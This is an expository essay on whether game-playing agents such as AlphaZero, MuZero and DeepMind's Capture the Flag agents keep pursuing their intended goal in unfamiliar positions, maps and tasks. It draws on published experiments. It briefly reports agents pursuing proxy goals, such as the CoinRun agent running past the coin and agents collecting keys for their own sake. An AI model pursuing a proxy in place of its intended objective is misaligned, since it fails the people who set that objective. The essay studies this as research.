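We can't tell how much of KataGo's flexibility comes from its varied training, though, because Wu also changed the network's design. He gave it the komi and the rules as inputs and added layers that summarize the whole board, whatever its size. The new input made it possible for the network to use the komi, and varied training made doing so useful. Wu measured the effect of removing several of KataGo's other features one at a time, but he didn't do this for the varied settings.

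*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) still counts KataGo among the strongest open-source Go programs, and cites its use of varied starting positions as an early example of a technique that other researchers have since developed.

Zahavy and colleagues note that superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents trained to beat them. When researchers tested defenses in 2024, some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained opponents.

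### Puzzles composed to fool chess programs

Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind ran the most direct test of AlphaZero on positions unlike its training games. They retrained AlphaZero for the test and assembled two sets of chess positions that are hard for computers but that people can often solve.

Each puzzle in the Challenge set takes several moves, and AlphaZero gets credit only if it finds the right move at every step. The Penrose set is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who published a chess puzzle in the hope of learning what is special about the human brain. In his puzzle, White can draw by keeping the king on white squares, and any other move loses. The set has 53 positions, including variations on Penrose's puzzle and other fortresses, which are positions where one side can't break through the other's defense no matter how many extra pieces it has.

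The Penrose set tests whether AlphaZero can evaluate a position as a win, a draw or a loss, not whether it can find the right move. These outcomes count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and AlphaZero's estimate after searching must be within 0.25 of the correct value.

Ordinary AlphaZero solved only 11.76% of the Challenge set and 3.64% of the Penrose set. Zahavy and colleagues then trained another copy with the same algorithm, but started half of its games from randomly chosen puzzles instead of the normal starting position. They didn't give it the solutions, so it had to play both sides of each puzzle and learn from the results.

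That one change raised its scores to 76.47% and 96.23%. The researchers then added three more changes, one after another:

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Some also start partway through a Challenge puzzle | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random choice among early moves | 94.11% | 96.23% |
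| Counter for the 50-move rule starts at different values | 94.11% | 100% |

The extra changes addressed a different problem, with puzzles that require a long series of exact moves. AlphaZero may never play the whole series by chance, and then it never gets the result that would teach it the solution. Starting partway through the series shortens it, but also comes closer to giving a hint, because those positions lie on the path to the solution. More random moves make AlphaZero more likely to find the right one.

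The last change helped with fortresses. A counter tracks how close a game is to a draw under the 50-move rule. When a fortress starts with the counter at 80 out of 100, the draw is at most 20 single moves away unless someone captures a piece or moves a pawn. AlphaZero can then learn much sooner that neither side is making progress.

### Did AlphaZero learn about fortresses or memorize the answers?

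AlphaZero's score of 96.23% on positions it had practiced shows that its network and search can handle those positions, but not that it could handle new ones. The researchers had to keep some positions out of training to test that.

In one experiment, the researchers divided the Penrose set at random, let AlphaZero start games from 36 positions and tested it on the other 17. It solved 15 of the 17 (88.24%). Because the division was random, most of the unseen positions closely resembled some of the 36.

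In the other experiment, the researchers held back Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations, also 17 positions in total. AlphaZero trained on the remaining 36, which included a second puzzle with a similar idea, and solved only 2 of the 17 test positions (11.76%).

The two experiments used the same network, search, reward and number of training puzzles, and differed only in which puzzles AlphaZero practiced. The comparison is therefore good evidence that breadth of training matters, and that it has to be the right kind of breadth. AlphaZero learned from thirty-six positions to judge variations of positions it had seen, but it didn't learn a general idea of a fortress that it could apply to Penrose's original.

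The numbers are small, however, and 17 positions that include variations of one puzzle provide less evidence than 17 unrelated ones would. The two groups of test positions also may not have been equally hard. Zahavy and colleagues give no separate score for ordinary AlphaZero on each group, so some of the gap between 15 and 2 could come from the difficulty of Penrose's original and its variations.

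The 3.64% score for ordinary AlphaZero is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper the same kind of AlphaZero, with the same amount of search, scores 40.88% on the Penrose set and 28.89% on the Challenge set. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Starting games from the puzzles produced a large improvement whichever figures are right, but the score may have risen from about two fifths to nearly all of the puzzles, rather than from almost none.

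### Would a stronger AlphaZero have done better?

All the training experiments used a "fast" configuration of AlphaZero, which learned from smaller batches of positions and trained in less than a day instead of a week. It played noticeably worse than full AlphaZero. At test time it ran a million simulations per position, compared with the 800 AlphaZero used in training, but it was still weaker than the program that beat Stockfish.

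Zahavy and colleagues also tested a fully trained version, which matched the published AlphaZero's results against Stockfish. They gave it 100 million simulations, a hundred times more than the fast version. On 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, it scored 66%, compared with 32% for the fast version. On the Penrose set, it scored 45%, compared with the fast version's 41%. The extra training and search helped a great deal with ordinary hard puzzles but very little with fortresses.

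This fits the idea that AlphaZero's trouble with fortresses comes from what it trained on. Extra search helps when the answer lies a few moves deeper, but in a fortress both sides can shuffle their pieces for dozens of moves, and the search keeps averaging the same mistaken estimates.

Other programs also get many of the Penrose positions wrong. Stockfish 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero, got 32% of the set right with 20 minutes per move, and Stockfish 15 got 57%. People had picked these positions because chess programs misjudge them, so we can't use low scores on them to estimate how often AlphaZero goes wrong in ordinary unfamiliar positions. The fully trained AlphaZero solved 94% of 560 difficult puzzles from the chess site Lichess.

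### Variety that was not aimed at the puzzles

A developer usually won't know in advance which positions the system will play badly, so Zahavy and colleagues tried a more general way to vary training. They trained ten AlphaZero players that shared one network, and gave nine of them extra reward for reaching positions different from those their teammates reached. The tenth earned reward only for game results. Together, the ten played as many training games as a single AlphaZero would have.

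The player trained only on results was rated about 30 Elo points higher than ordinary AlphaZero. In the full version, it solved 50% of the Penrose puzzles, compared with AlphaZero's 45%, and 42% of the Challenge puzzles, compared with 30%, though the Challenge set is so small that this is a difference of about two puzzles. In the fast version, it did worse than AlphaZero on the Challenge set, solving 16% compared with 29%, and no better on the Penrose set.

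Some members of the team solved Penrose positions that ordinary AlphaZero and their teammates could not, without having practiced those positions. So general variety can, by luck, fix a few of a player's weaknesses. But it helped any one player much less, and less reliably, than practicing positions closely related to the test positions.

### A wrong goal or a wrong forecast?

In these puzzles, AlphaZero could have been pursuing the wrong goal or bad at telling what leads to a win. Its estimates suggest the second. Penrose's original puzzle is a draw, but AlphaZero's network predicted a win, and after searching, AlphaZero predicted a loss. It also gave roughly equal probability to the moves that draw and the moves that lose.

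One puzzle from the Challenge set shows how an inaccurate value estimate can lead to a losing move. Black is about to promote a pawn to a queen. Only Kc1 saves the game for White, who can then answer the promotion by locking the position with a bishop move to b1. AlphaZero's value estimate rated every legal move as winning, and it chose a wrong one. After self-play from the puzzles, it judged the position correctly and found Kc1.

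One could argue that this is still goal misgeneralization. The search maximizes estimated results, not winning itself. High estimates went along with winning in training but don't in these puzzles, so one could describe the value estimate as a proxy that AlphaZero pursues competently even when that doesn't lead to a win. The improvement after retraining doesn't refute this, since more varied training might correct either a wrong goal or a wrong forecast.

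But AlphaZero does not fit this description well. An agent that pursues a proxy should do so with some consistency, as the CoinRun agent does when it runs past the coin to the end of the level. AlphaZero's network and search gave contradictory assessments of Penrose's position, and its choices served no obvious alternative objective. Also, whenever the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result under the rules instead of the value estimate, whereas the CoinRun agent ignores the coin even when it is nearby.

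By the definitions used here, these are mostly capability failures. AlphaZero was still choosing moves by their expected result, but it could no longer predict the result. We could check this directly by giving ordinary AlphaZero a fortress with the 50-move counter almost at its limit. If it has only misjudged the distant result, its estimate should move to a draw as soon as the search can reach one, and the losing side should steer for that draw. If it were pursuing something else, it should pass up the draw.

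In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess program, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard for a win. Rybka was an older kind of program with no self-trained network, but Zahavy and colleagues cite the game as an example of the same weakness. A program that wrongly expects to win will turn down a draw and play on until it loses, and an observer who sees only the moves may mistake its misjudgment for a different goal.

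## What changed when MuZero had to learn the rules for itself?

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine the position after each move, the legal moves there, and the result of any game it plays to the end. These exact results limit how wrong AlphaZero can be. When Leela misjudged an endgame, the mistake lasted only until its search reached the end of the game. MuZero's search has no exact results to correct it, because a network predicts everything inside the search. If MuZero still plays to win, then such play doesn't depend on giving the search the rules.

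### Three learned functions

MuZero's network consists of three functions, which DeepMind trained together. The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation. It receives the last 8 board positions in Go, the last 100 in chess (to predict draws correctly), and the last 32 screens in Atari, along with the actions that led to them. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy p and a value estimate v, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network.

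$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Here o stands for observations, s for hidden states, a for actions and r for predicted rewards, and k is the number of steps MuZero has simulated from the real position.

For training, the program picks a position from a recorded game, encodes it with h and applies g five times, using the actions that MuZero really took. It then compares the predictions at each step with the record:

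$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big]$$

Each ℓ measures the error of one prediction. The reward that the game gave is u, the target for the value estimate is z, and π is again the share of the search's visits that each action received. (As with AlphaZero, a small penalty for large weights completes the formula.)

In board games, players earn no reward before the end, so DeepMind drops the reward term and sets z to the final result. In Atari, the reward is the points scored, and z is the sum of the next ten rewards and the search's estimate of the rewards after them. Each step of delay also shrinks a reward by 0.3%, so a point that arrives 1,000 steps later counts for about 5% of an immediate one. "Playing to win" therefore describes MuZero's objective in chess, but in Atari its objective is to score points, with earlier points counting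 for more.

The formula doesn't require MuZero to reproduce the board or the screen, so the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict rewards, values and the search's choices. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classes MuZero as a "planning-oriented" latent world model, where "latent" means that the model predicts hidden states rather than pictures.

### Searching without rules

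MuZero uses nearly the same Monte Carlo tree search as AlphaZero, but the positions in its tree are hidden states. When a simulation tries a new action, the dynamics function g computes the next hidden state, and the prediction function f computes that state's value estimate and move probabilities.

| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The position after a move | Exact, from the rules | A prediction from g |
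| The legal moves | Exact, everywhere in the tree | Exact in the current position only |
| The result of a finished game | Exact, from the rules | A prediction from f |

MuZero still receives some rules. The real game provides the legal moves in the current position, carries out MuZero's chosen move and returns the result at the end. Deeper in the tree, its search may include illegal moves, though *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports that the network quickly learns not to propose moves that never occur in its training games.

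The search can also continue after a game ends. During training, DeepMind treats a finished game as a situation that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same result however many moves the search adds.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, checked whether this works. They trained small versions of MuZero with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures, then examined a search tree from Gomoku, a game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one line of the tree, Black had already won, but the search continued and White also completed a row of five. The value estimate still favored Black. This suggests that the network had learned which player wins and wasn't just reacting to a row of five, although no one had given its search the rule that the first row ends the game. Across 500 games, value estimates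 remained accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end.

But this knowledge is only as good as the training that produced it. If we again reversed the rules of chess without retraining either program, AlphaZero would at least avoid giving a losing checkmate near the end of the game. MuZero represents winning only in its learned value estimate, so its search would still predict a win after checkmate, and it should deliver the mate even when it is one move away.

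### How strong MuZero was, and how little the tests varied

DeepMind trained a separate MuZero agent for each game. The chess and shogi agents matched AlphaZero's performance, and the Go agent slightly exceeded it despite using a smaller network for each step of the search.

DeepMind scored the 57 Atari games on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best agent, which didn't plan. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

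Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds but kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer. At each search length, it played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with an exact simulator. In Atari, MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move, improved slightly up to about 100, and then leveled off. It played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy. DeepMind suggests that longer searches may help less in Atari because the learned model is less accurate there.

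These results are weak evidence of how MuZero would play in unfamiliar situations. The Atari simulator has no randomness of its own, so DeepMind varied the tests by making the agent wait for up to 30 steps before playing or by starting it from positions that human experts had reached. MuZero scored about 5% less in Ms. Pacman and 46% less in Q\*bert from the human positions than after waiting. The rules, graphics and levels stayed the same, so an agent with a habit tied to those levels, like the Pong agents that tracked their opponent's paddle, could still score very highly.

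MuZero also failed at a few games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, 0 in Pitfall and 0.4 in Venture, while human testers averaged 4,753, 6,464 and 1,188 points respectively. Random play also earns nothing in Montezuma's Revenge or Venture, so an untrained agent has almost no reward to learn from in those two games. MuZero seems to have failed to find the objective rather than pursued a different one.

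### The model is least accurate where the agent rarely goes

A search can only improve on the policy if its predictions are accurate for actions the policy wouldn't have chosen. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions in three single-player tasks: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Atari's Breakout. They trained 30 agents for each of the first two tasks and 20 for Breakout.

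One experiment started from situations that the agents had met and covered every possible sequence of the next four or eight actions. It compared the total reward that each sequence would earn in the real task with the total that the model predicted. The model's error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to take. Errors also grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own behavior.

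The researchers also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate for the better policies that the agents learned later. This limits planning, since a search won't find a better way to play if the model doesn't score it higher.

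In another experiment, He and colleagues measured how much this matters for planning. They ran the search with the network's usual prior P and with a uniform prior, which gives every move the same probability and lets the search explore freely. They tested each prior with MuZero's learned model and with the real task, which served as a perfect model. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model.

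With the uniform prior, the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it gave some useful guidance, but far less than the perfect model did. With the usual prior, planning with the learned model improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the perfect model. Planning with the learned model never beat the policy in Breakout.

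He and colleagues argue that this happens because the prior keeps the search among actions that the model can predict. In Cart Pole, they found that the model's errors during search were smaller with the usual prior than with the uniform one.

In AlphaZero, good estimated results can outweigh a move's low prior if the search runs enough simulations. The same can happen in MuZero, but exploring low-prior moves takes the search to where its predictions are worst, so an agent built this way is more tied to what it has practiced.

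However, the experiment was a harsher test than ordinary play, because MuZero normally has its value estimates to help it. Also, none of the three tasks was a board game. Guei and colleagues found that errors grew more slowly in 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku than in Atari. In Go, some value estimates were too high and others too low, so averaging many of them reduced the error. More search kept improving play in both board games, but searches of several thousand simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

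Even in the board games, the model had trouble with unfamiliar positions. Guei and colleagues tested their trained networks on positions from the agents' first games, when the agents still played badly. The networks' errors were generally larger on these positions, and some stones in the reconstructed pictures were blurred or in the wrong place. AlphaZero has a similar weakness, because it too stops visiting the positions that follow from bad moves. But in MuZero the weakness can affect the predicted consequences of a move as well as the move's evaluation.

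### Taking the search away after training

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested how well MuZero plays without search after training with it. The eight tasks were two Atari games (Ms. Pacman and Hero), a simplified Pac-Man game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and three simulated control problems.

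MuZero uses search to produce the targets that its policy learns from, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues trained variants that used search for only some of these purposes. On their scale, an untrained agent scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

| Variant | Full search for training targets | Search for training moves | Search in the test | Median score |
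|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The agents whose search was removed only after training kept about 90% of their performance. So for most of these tasks, search helped by training the policy and by influencing which situations the agent learned from.

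The agents' results varied widely around the median. When tested without search, they kept 97% of their score in Minipacman but only 56% in Go and 33% in Acrobot, where they had to swing up a double pendulum and balance it.

The results so far come from tasks like those the agents had trained on. To study new situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes that a program generated at random. They then tested the agents, with varying amounts of search, on new mazes from the same program and on a hand-made maze of a different kind.

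Searching more with the learned model hardly made up for having trained on few mazes, which is evidence against the idea that planning makes an agent robust. Performance rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Search helped more when the researchers replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. Even then, performance leveled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the test mazes.

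When agents planned with a perfect simulator, the number of training mazes accounted for about three times as much of the variation in reward as the amount of search did, judging by the test statistics that Hamrick and colleagues report. That ratio depends on the ranges they chose, but they varied the amount of search over a much wider range than the number of mazes.

A perfect simulator wasn't enough because the search still relied on a learned policy and learned value estimates, which had not adapted to the new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues showed how fragile the value estimates can be by replacing the tree search with one that ignored the policy, tried actions in an arbitrary order and picked the action with the highest estimated value. Performance dropped sharply, even with the perfect simulator and on familiar tasks. In Sokoban, where the agent has five possible actions, five simulations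 were enough to try each action once, but choosing the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy.

Ruoss and colleagues found the opposite in chess, where AlphaZero played better from its value estimates than from its policy. So learned estimates of success aren't generally more reliable than learned habits. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the estimates go wrong for actions the agent rarely takes, and He and colleagues later found the same pattern in the model's reward predictions.

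### More levels or a better learner?

Minipacman is a small game, but Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison on Procgen in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. Procgen is a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels, meaning that a program creates each level's layout and look. The agents trained on a fixed number of levels and were then tested on new ones without further training (zero-shot).

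Using 500 training levels, the researchers changed the design step by step, starting from a Q-learning agent, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action and doesn't plan. This agent shared MuZero's network and most of its other settings, and scored 0.36 out of a possible 1. Training it to predict five steps ahead, without using those predictions to plan, raised the score to 0.45. MuZero itself, with planning, scored 0.50. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning a model, and about a third came from the rest of MuZero's method, including its search.

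They then added self-supervised learning, in which the network learns from its observations as well as from rewards. One version had to reconstruct the screen. A contrastive version had to pick out the true future observation from among others, and a self-predictive version had to predict its own later hidden states. All three improved the average score.

Finally, Anand and colleagues kept each design fixed and changed the number of training levels. These are the average scores on new levels:

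| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive learning | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

MuZero's score on its training levels stayed between 0.71 and 0.73, so an observer who saw only those levels would have judged the agent trained on 10 levels to be as good as the one trained on unlimited levels. But almost nothing the 10-level agent had learned was useful on new levels.

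This is strong evidence for breadth, since none of the four designs could make up for seeing only 10 levels. But design mattered more as the levels became more varied. Self-supervised learning added at most 0.06 with 10 levels and between 0.12 and 0.25 with unlimited ones. The two explanations are not simply rivals, because some designs make much better use of varied experience than others. (The researchers trained only one agent per design at 10 and 100 levels, so small differences there mean little.)

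Self-supervision seems to help by keeping details that MuZero would otherwise discard. In Chaser, a Procgen maze game, Anand and colleagues turned the hidden states back into pictures. Ordinary MuZero's hidden state recorded the character's exact current position but lost track of its position when the model looked five steps ahead. Adding self-prediction raised the score on new Chaser levels from 0.24 to 0.89. But in Dodgeball, the contrastive version of self-supervision lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.29.

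A higher score on new levels still doesn't show which goal an agent pursues, because new levels from the same generator usually keep the features that accompanied reward in training. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end of the level normally scores as well as one that seeks the coin. The low scores don't show the agents' goals either, because Anand and colleagues report only how much reward the agents earned.

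### When the objective itself changes

In Procgen, the levels change but the reward stays much the same. Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, where they could change the task itself.

When only the target's location was new, both MuZero and Q-learning succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three tasks tested. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. Q-learning succeeded in 6.8% of attempts at the new tasks, so MuZero's design helped.

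Training on 45 tasks didn't produce better results. MuZero succeeded on 17.7% of attempts at new tasks, against 10.8% for Q-learning. This result doesn't isolate the effect of more varied training, because with the same amount of practice MuZero had also learned its 45 training tasks less well, at 77.2%. Self-supervised learning, which had helped a lot in Procgen, gave no clear benefit here either.

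Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may represent mostly what mattered for the training tasks. The agent must also discover what earns reward in a new task before it can pursue that reward. It can't do this by planning alone, because the search maximizes rewards and values that the network learned to predict on other tasks.

Planning works differently when people supply the goal directly. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a planner on recorded movements through simple mazes, with no rewards at all. At test time, they gave it an image of the target situation. The planner looked for actions whose predicted hidden states came close to the hidden state of that image:

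$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\lVert h(s_{\text{goal}}) - f(\hat z_t, a_t) \big\rVert$$

In this formula, h encodes an image, f predicts the hidden state that follows ẑ after action a, and H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

The researchers compared the planner with five methods that learn a policy for reaching goals. In a fixed layout of two rooms, with plenty of good data, the planner did worst, reaching the goal 80% of the time while the others reached it 86% to 100% of the time. On maze layouts that were not in the training data, the planner did best, including when all the agents had trained on only five layouts and the new ones were very different.

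Hamrick and colleagues' agents, by contrast, gained little from planning in new mazes. A likely reason is that MuZero's search depends on a learned policy and value estimate, which have to carry over to the new maze along with the model. Sobal and colleagues' planner needs neither, so only its predictions about movement have to carry over.

The separate goal also makes this planner easy to redirect. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost, and the planner avoided the target situation instead of approaching it, without retraining. The design that makes it pursue a goal so consistently also means that the researchers chose the goal. MuZero had to learn from the results of its games what leads to a win, so its aim can go wrong in unfamiliar situations in a way that a supplied target can't.

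## What did the Capture the Flag agents pursue, and did it hold on new maps with new teammates?

AlphaZero and MuZero choose moves by searching, and in board games both learn to predict the final result. Each Capture the Flag agent instead used a network that turned what it saw straight into an action, without comparing possible futures, and it learned from events during the match rather than from the result. If these agents played to win, they must have learned to do so less directly.

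### Five minutes, two flags and a new map every time

Two teams start from bases at opposite ends of a map, and each base holds a flag. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, and scores a capture by carrying it to their own base while their own flag is there. Players can tag opponents, which makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to their base after a delay. A player who touches their own team's dropped flag returns it to base, while an opponent who touches it picks it up. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

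DeepMind called its agent FTW, for "For The Win". The agent sees the game from its own character's viewpoint, as a human player does, but at a resolution of only 84 by 84 pixels. Fifteen times a second it chooses one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging, which makes 4,500 choices in a match. It has no map and can't communicate with its teammate. Since it sees only what is in front of it, it needs a memory to find its way back to a base it has visited.

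Jaderberg and colleagues used two kinds of map. The indoor maps are mazes of rooms and corridors on a grid of 13 by 13 or 17 by 17 cells, and a program generates a new one for every game. The outdoor maps are hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti. The researchers generated 1,000 of these and reserved ten for testing.

The researchers also rotated each indoor map at random so that agents couldn't navigate by the sky. But other features stayed the same on every indoor map, including the color of each base, which always matched its team. An agent that had learned to run to the room in the other team's color would do about as well on new maps as one that had learned to look for the flag.

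The agents' teammates and opponents also varied during training. DeepMind trained 30 agents at once in two-against-two matches. For each match, the program picked one agent at random and then three others, favoring those of similar skill. An agent that the first would beat half the time was about seven times as likely to be picked as one it would beat five times out of six. The program then split the four into teams at random, so an agent's opponent in one match could be its teammate in the next.

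### Rewards that evolve

Jaderberg and colleagues tried the most direct way to train an agent to win, which is to reward it only for match results. The agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, and it learned nothing. One number at the end of a match gives very little information about which of the agent's 4,500 choices were good.

They therefore rewarded the agents for events during the match. Quake III Arena already awards players points for some of these:

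| Event | Good or bad | Quake's own points |
|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | Good | 6 |
| My teammate captured the flag | Good | 5 |
| I tagged an opponent who had the flag | Good | 2 |
| I tagged an opponent who did not | Good | 1 |
| I picked up the flag | Good | 1 |
| I returned the flag | Good | 1 |
| My teammate picked up, or returned, the flag (two events) | Good | 0 |
| Someone tagged me, with or without the flag (two events) | Bad | 0 |
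| Opponents captured, picked up, or returned the flag (three events) | Bad | 0 |

Each FTW agent had its own weights for these 13 events instead of Quake's points. The weights began at random sizes, positive for the good events and negative for the bad ones. Training then had two levels, with different objectives:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,w(\rho_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

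At the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's network to earn as much reward as possible. The reward at step t is w(ρ), the agent's weight for the event ρ at that step, and γ discounts later rewards.

The outer level is population-based training, a form of artificial evolution that runs while the agents learn. From time to time, the program takes two agents from the population and uses their match results to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. If the estimate is below 70%, the losing agent copies the better one's network, event weights and training settings, such as the learning rate. Each copied event weight or setting then has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. The agent must play 1,000 more games before it can change this way again.

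Winning therefore affects the agents only through this copying. Based on the preprint's figures, an agent updated its network from weighted rewards about 625,000 times, once every 3,200 steps over about two billion steps. During that training, which spanned 450,000 games, it could copy another agent at most about 450 times.

In *Capture the Flag* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues write that the agents learn "all from a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team won. That describes only the outer level of training and understates how much people contributed. The researchers used Quake's list of events and decided which were good and which were bad. Changing a weight by 20% can't change its sign, so evolution could determine how much an agent cared about being tagged but could never make being tagged good.

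### How the weights shifted

Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This makes sense for a beginner, because a pickup is the first step towards a capture and happens by luck far more often than a capture does. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled.

The agents' behavior changed along with the weights. Jaderberg and colleagues used a program to sort two-second pieces of matches into 32 types of behavior. Waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear was common early in training. Following a teammate became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, as the penalty for enemy captures grew.

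Training removed the habit of following teammates, for example. An agent that always follows its partner is some help as an escort, but two players who split up can attack and defend at once. The 2019 account similarly attributes the change to agents learning to cooperate in more complementary ways.

### How far ahead the agents learned to look

DeepMind set the discount γ at 0.99 per step, and the agents took 15 steps a second. From these two numbers we can work out how short-sighted the inner level of training was. (The calculation is not DeepMind's.) A reward that arrives after s seconds counts for 0.99 to the power 15s:

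| Delay | Steps | Share of an immediate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 86% |
| 5 seconds | 75 | 47% |
| 10 seconds | 150 | 22% |
| 30 seconds | 450 | 1% |
| 1 minute | 900 | 0.01% |
| 5 minutes (a whole match) | 4,500 | Practically nothing |

Agents were selected for winning matches, while reinforcement learning trained each policy on more immediate events. Winning was not one of these 13 events, and adding it would hardly have changed what an agent learned to do before the last half minute of a match.

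The FTW agent's value estimate, unlike AlphaZero's, predicts future weighted reward, mostly over the next ten seconds or so.

A flag capture, on the other hand, was usually near enough to matter. Pairs of FTW agents finished an average of 16 flags ahead of pairs of humans, so they must have scored at least once every 19 seconds on average. The most natural description is therefore that the policy learned to try to capture flags, and to stop the other team from capturing them, over the next several seconds. Jaderberg and colleagues call the internal reward "a proxy for winning". They chose this proxy deliberately, whereas agents in other experiments picked up proxies by accident, such as collecting keys for their own sake.

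In most situations, an agent that pursues flags and one that pursues winning would act the same way, but they would act differently when the score and the clock matter. Suppose 20 seconds are left. An agent that pursues winning should stay home and defend if its team is one flag ahead, and give up defending and attack if its team is one flag behind. An agent that pursues flags over the next several seconds should play about the same way in both cases. Setting up such endings would be a simple and direct test of which goal the agents had.

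The FTW agents' large winning margins are weak evidence that they pursued flags. The agents kept scoring long after they had enough flags to win, whereas AlphaZero-style programs play slack moves once they are sure to win. But a bigger lead also makes a win safer, and a much stronger team loses nothing by building one.

The outer level might have corrected some of this short-sightedness. If an agent happened to play the last 20 seconds sensibly, it would win slightly more matches, and others would be more likely to copy its network. But copying was rare, and sensible play at the end would make much difference only if many matches between agents of similar skill had close scores.

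### New maps, bigger teams and human partners

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents mostly in tournaments on newly generated maps. The indoor agents had trained only in teams of two on maps of size 13 and 17, but the tests included maps of size 13 to 21 and teams of one to four. Teams were mixed at random, so an agent might play beside a weaker version of itself or one of Quake's built-in bots, which follow a script and have complete information about the map. The researchers concluded that the agents were robust to all these changes.

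Win rates measure only relative strength, so if every learning agent got worse on large maps, their win rates against each other might not change. The bots are a useful check because they learned nothing from small maps that could fail on large ones.

The agents' use of memory is better evidence that they had learned more than a set of routes. At the start of a match on a new map, an agent mostly recalled places along the path it had just taken. Once it had found both bases, it mostly recalled their entrances. Remembering the entrances is useful on any map with two bases, including new ones, where a memorized route would almost always fail.

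Forty people with experience of first-person games also played with and against the agents. After two practice games against bots, each person played seven games in random teams on new indoor maps, without knowing which players were agents. Humans beat a team of two agents only when paired with an agent, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5%. The 2019 paper in *Science*, as quoted in PC Gamer's *The AI that kicked ass at Quake 3 CTF*, also gives the 16-flag margin.

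Human teammates were a bigger change for the agents than the new maps, because the agents had trained only with each other. Humans played differently, making 17% of their successful tags from long range, compared with 0.5% for agents. By the researchers' measure, the agents' style most resembled human play after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training, and then became less similar. Even so, people rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

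The agents could also have been winning through faster reactions and better aim. When an opponent came into view, they tried to tag it after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% for humans. The researchers lowered the agents' accuracy without retraining them, and with only 40% of tags hitting, a pair of agents still beat a pair of medium-level bots about 90% of the time.

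For the *Science* version, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. They report that strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, intermediate players won 12%, and two-person teams of testers looking for weaknesses won 30%. The delayed agents made about as many tags as humans but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. We would expect the opposite if the agents had learned to pursue tagging for its own sake.

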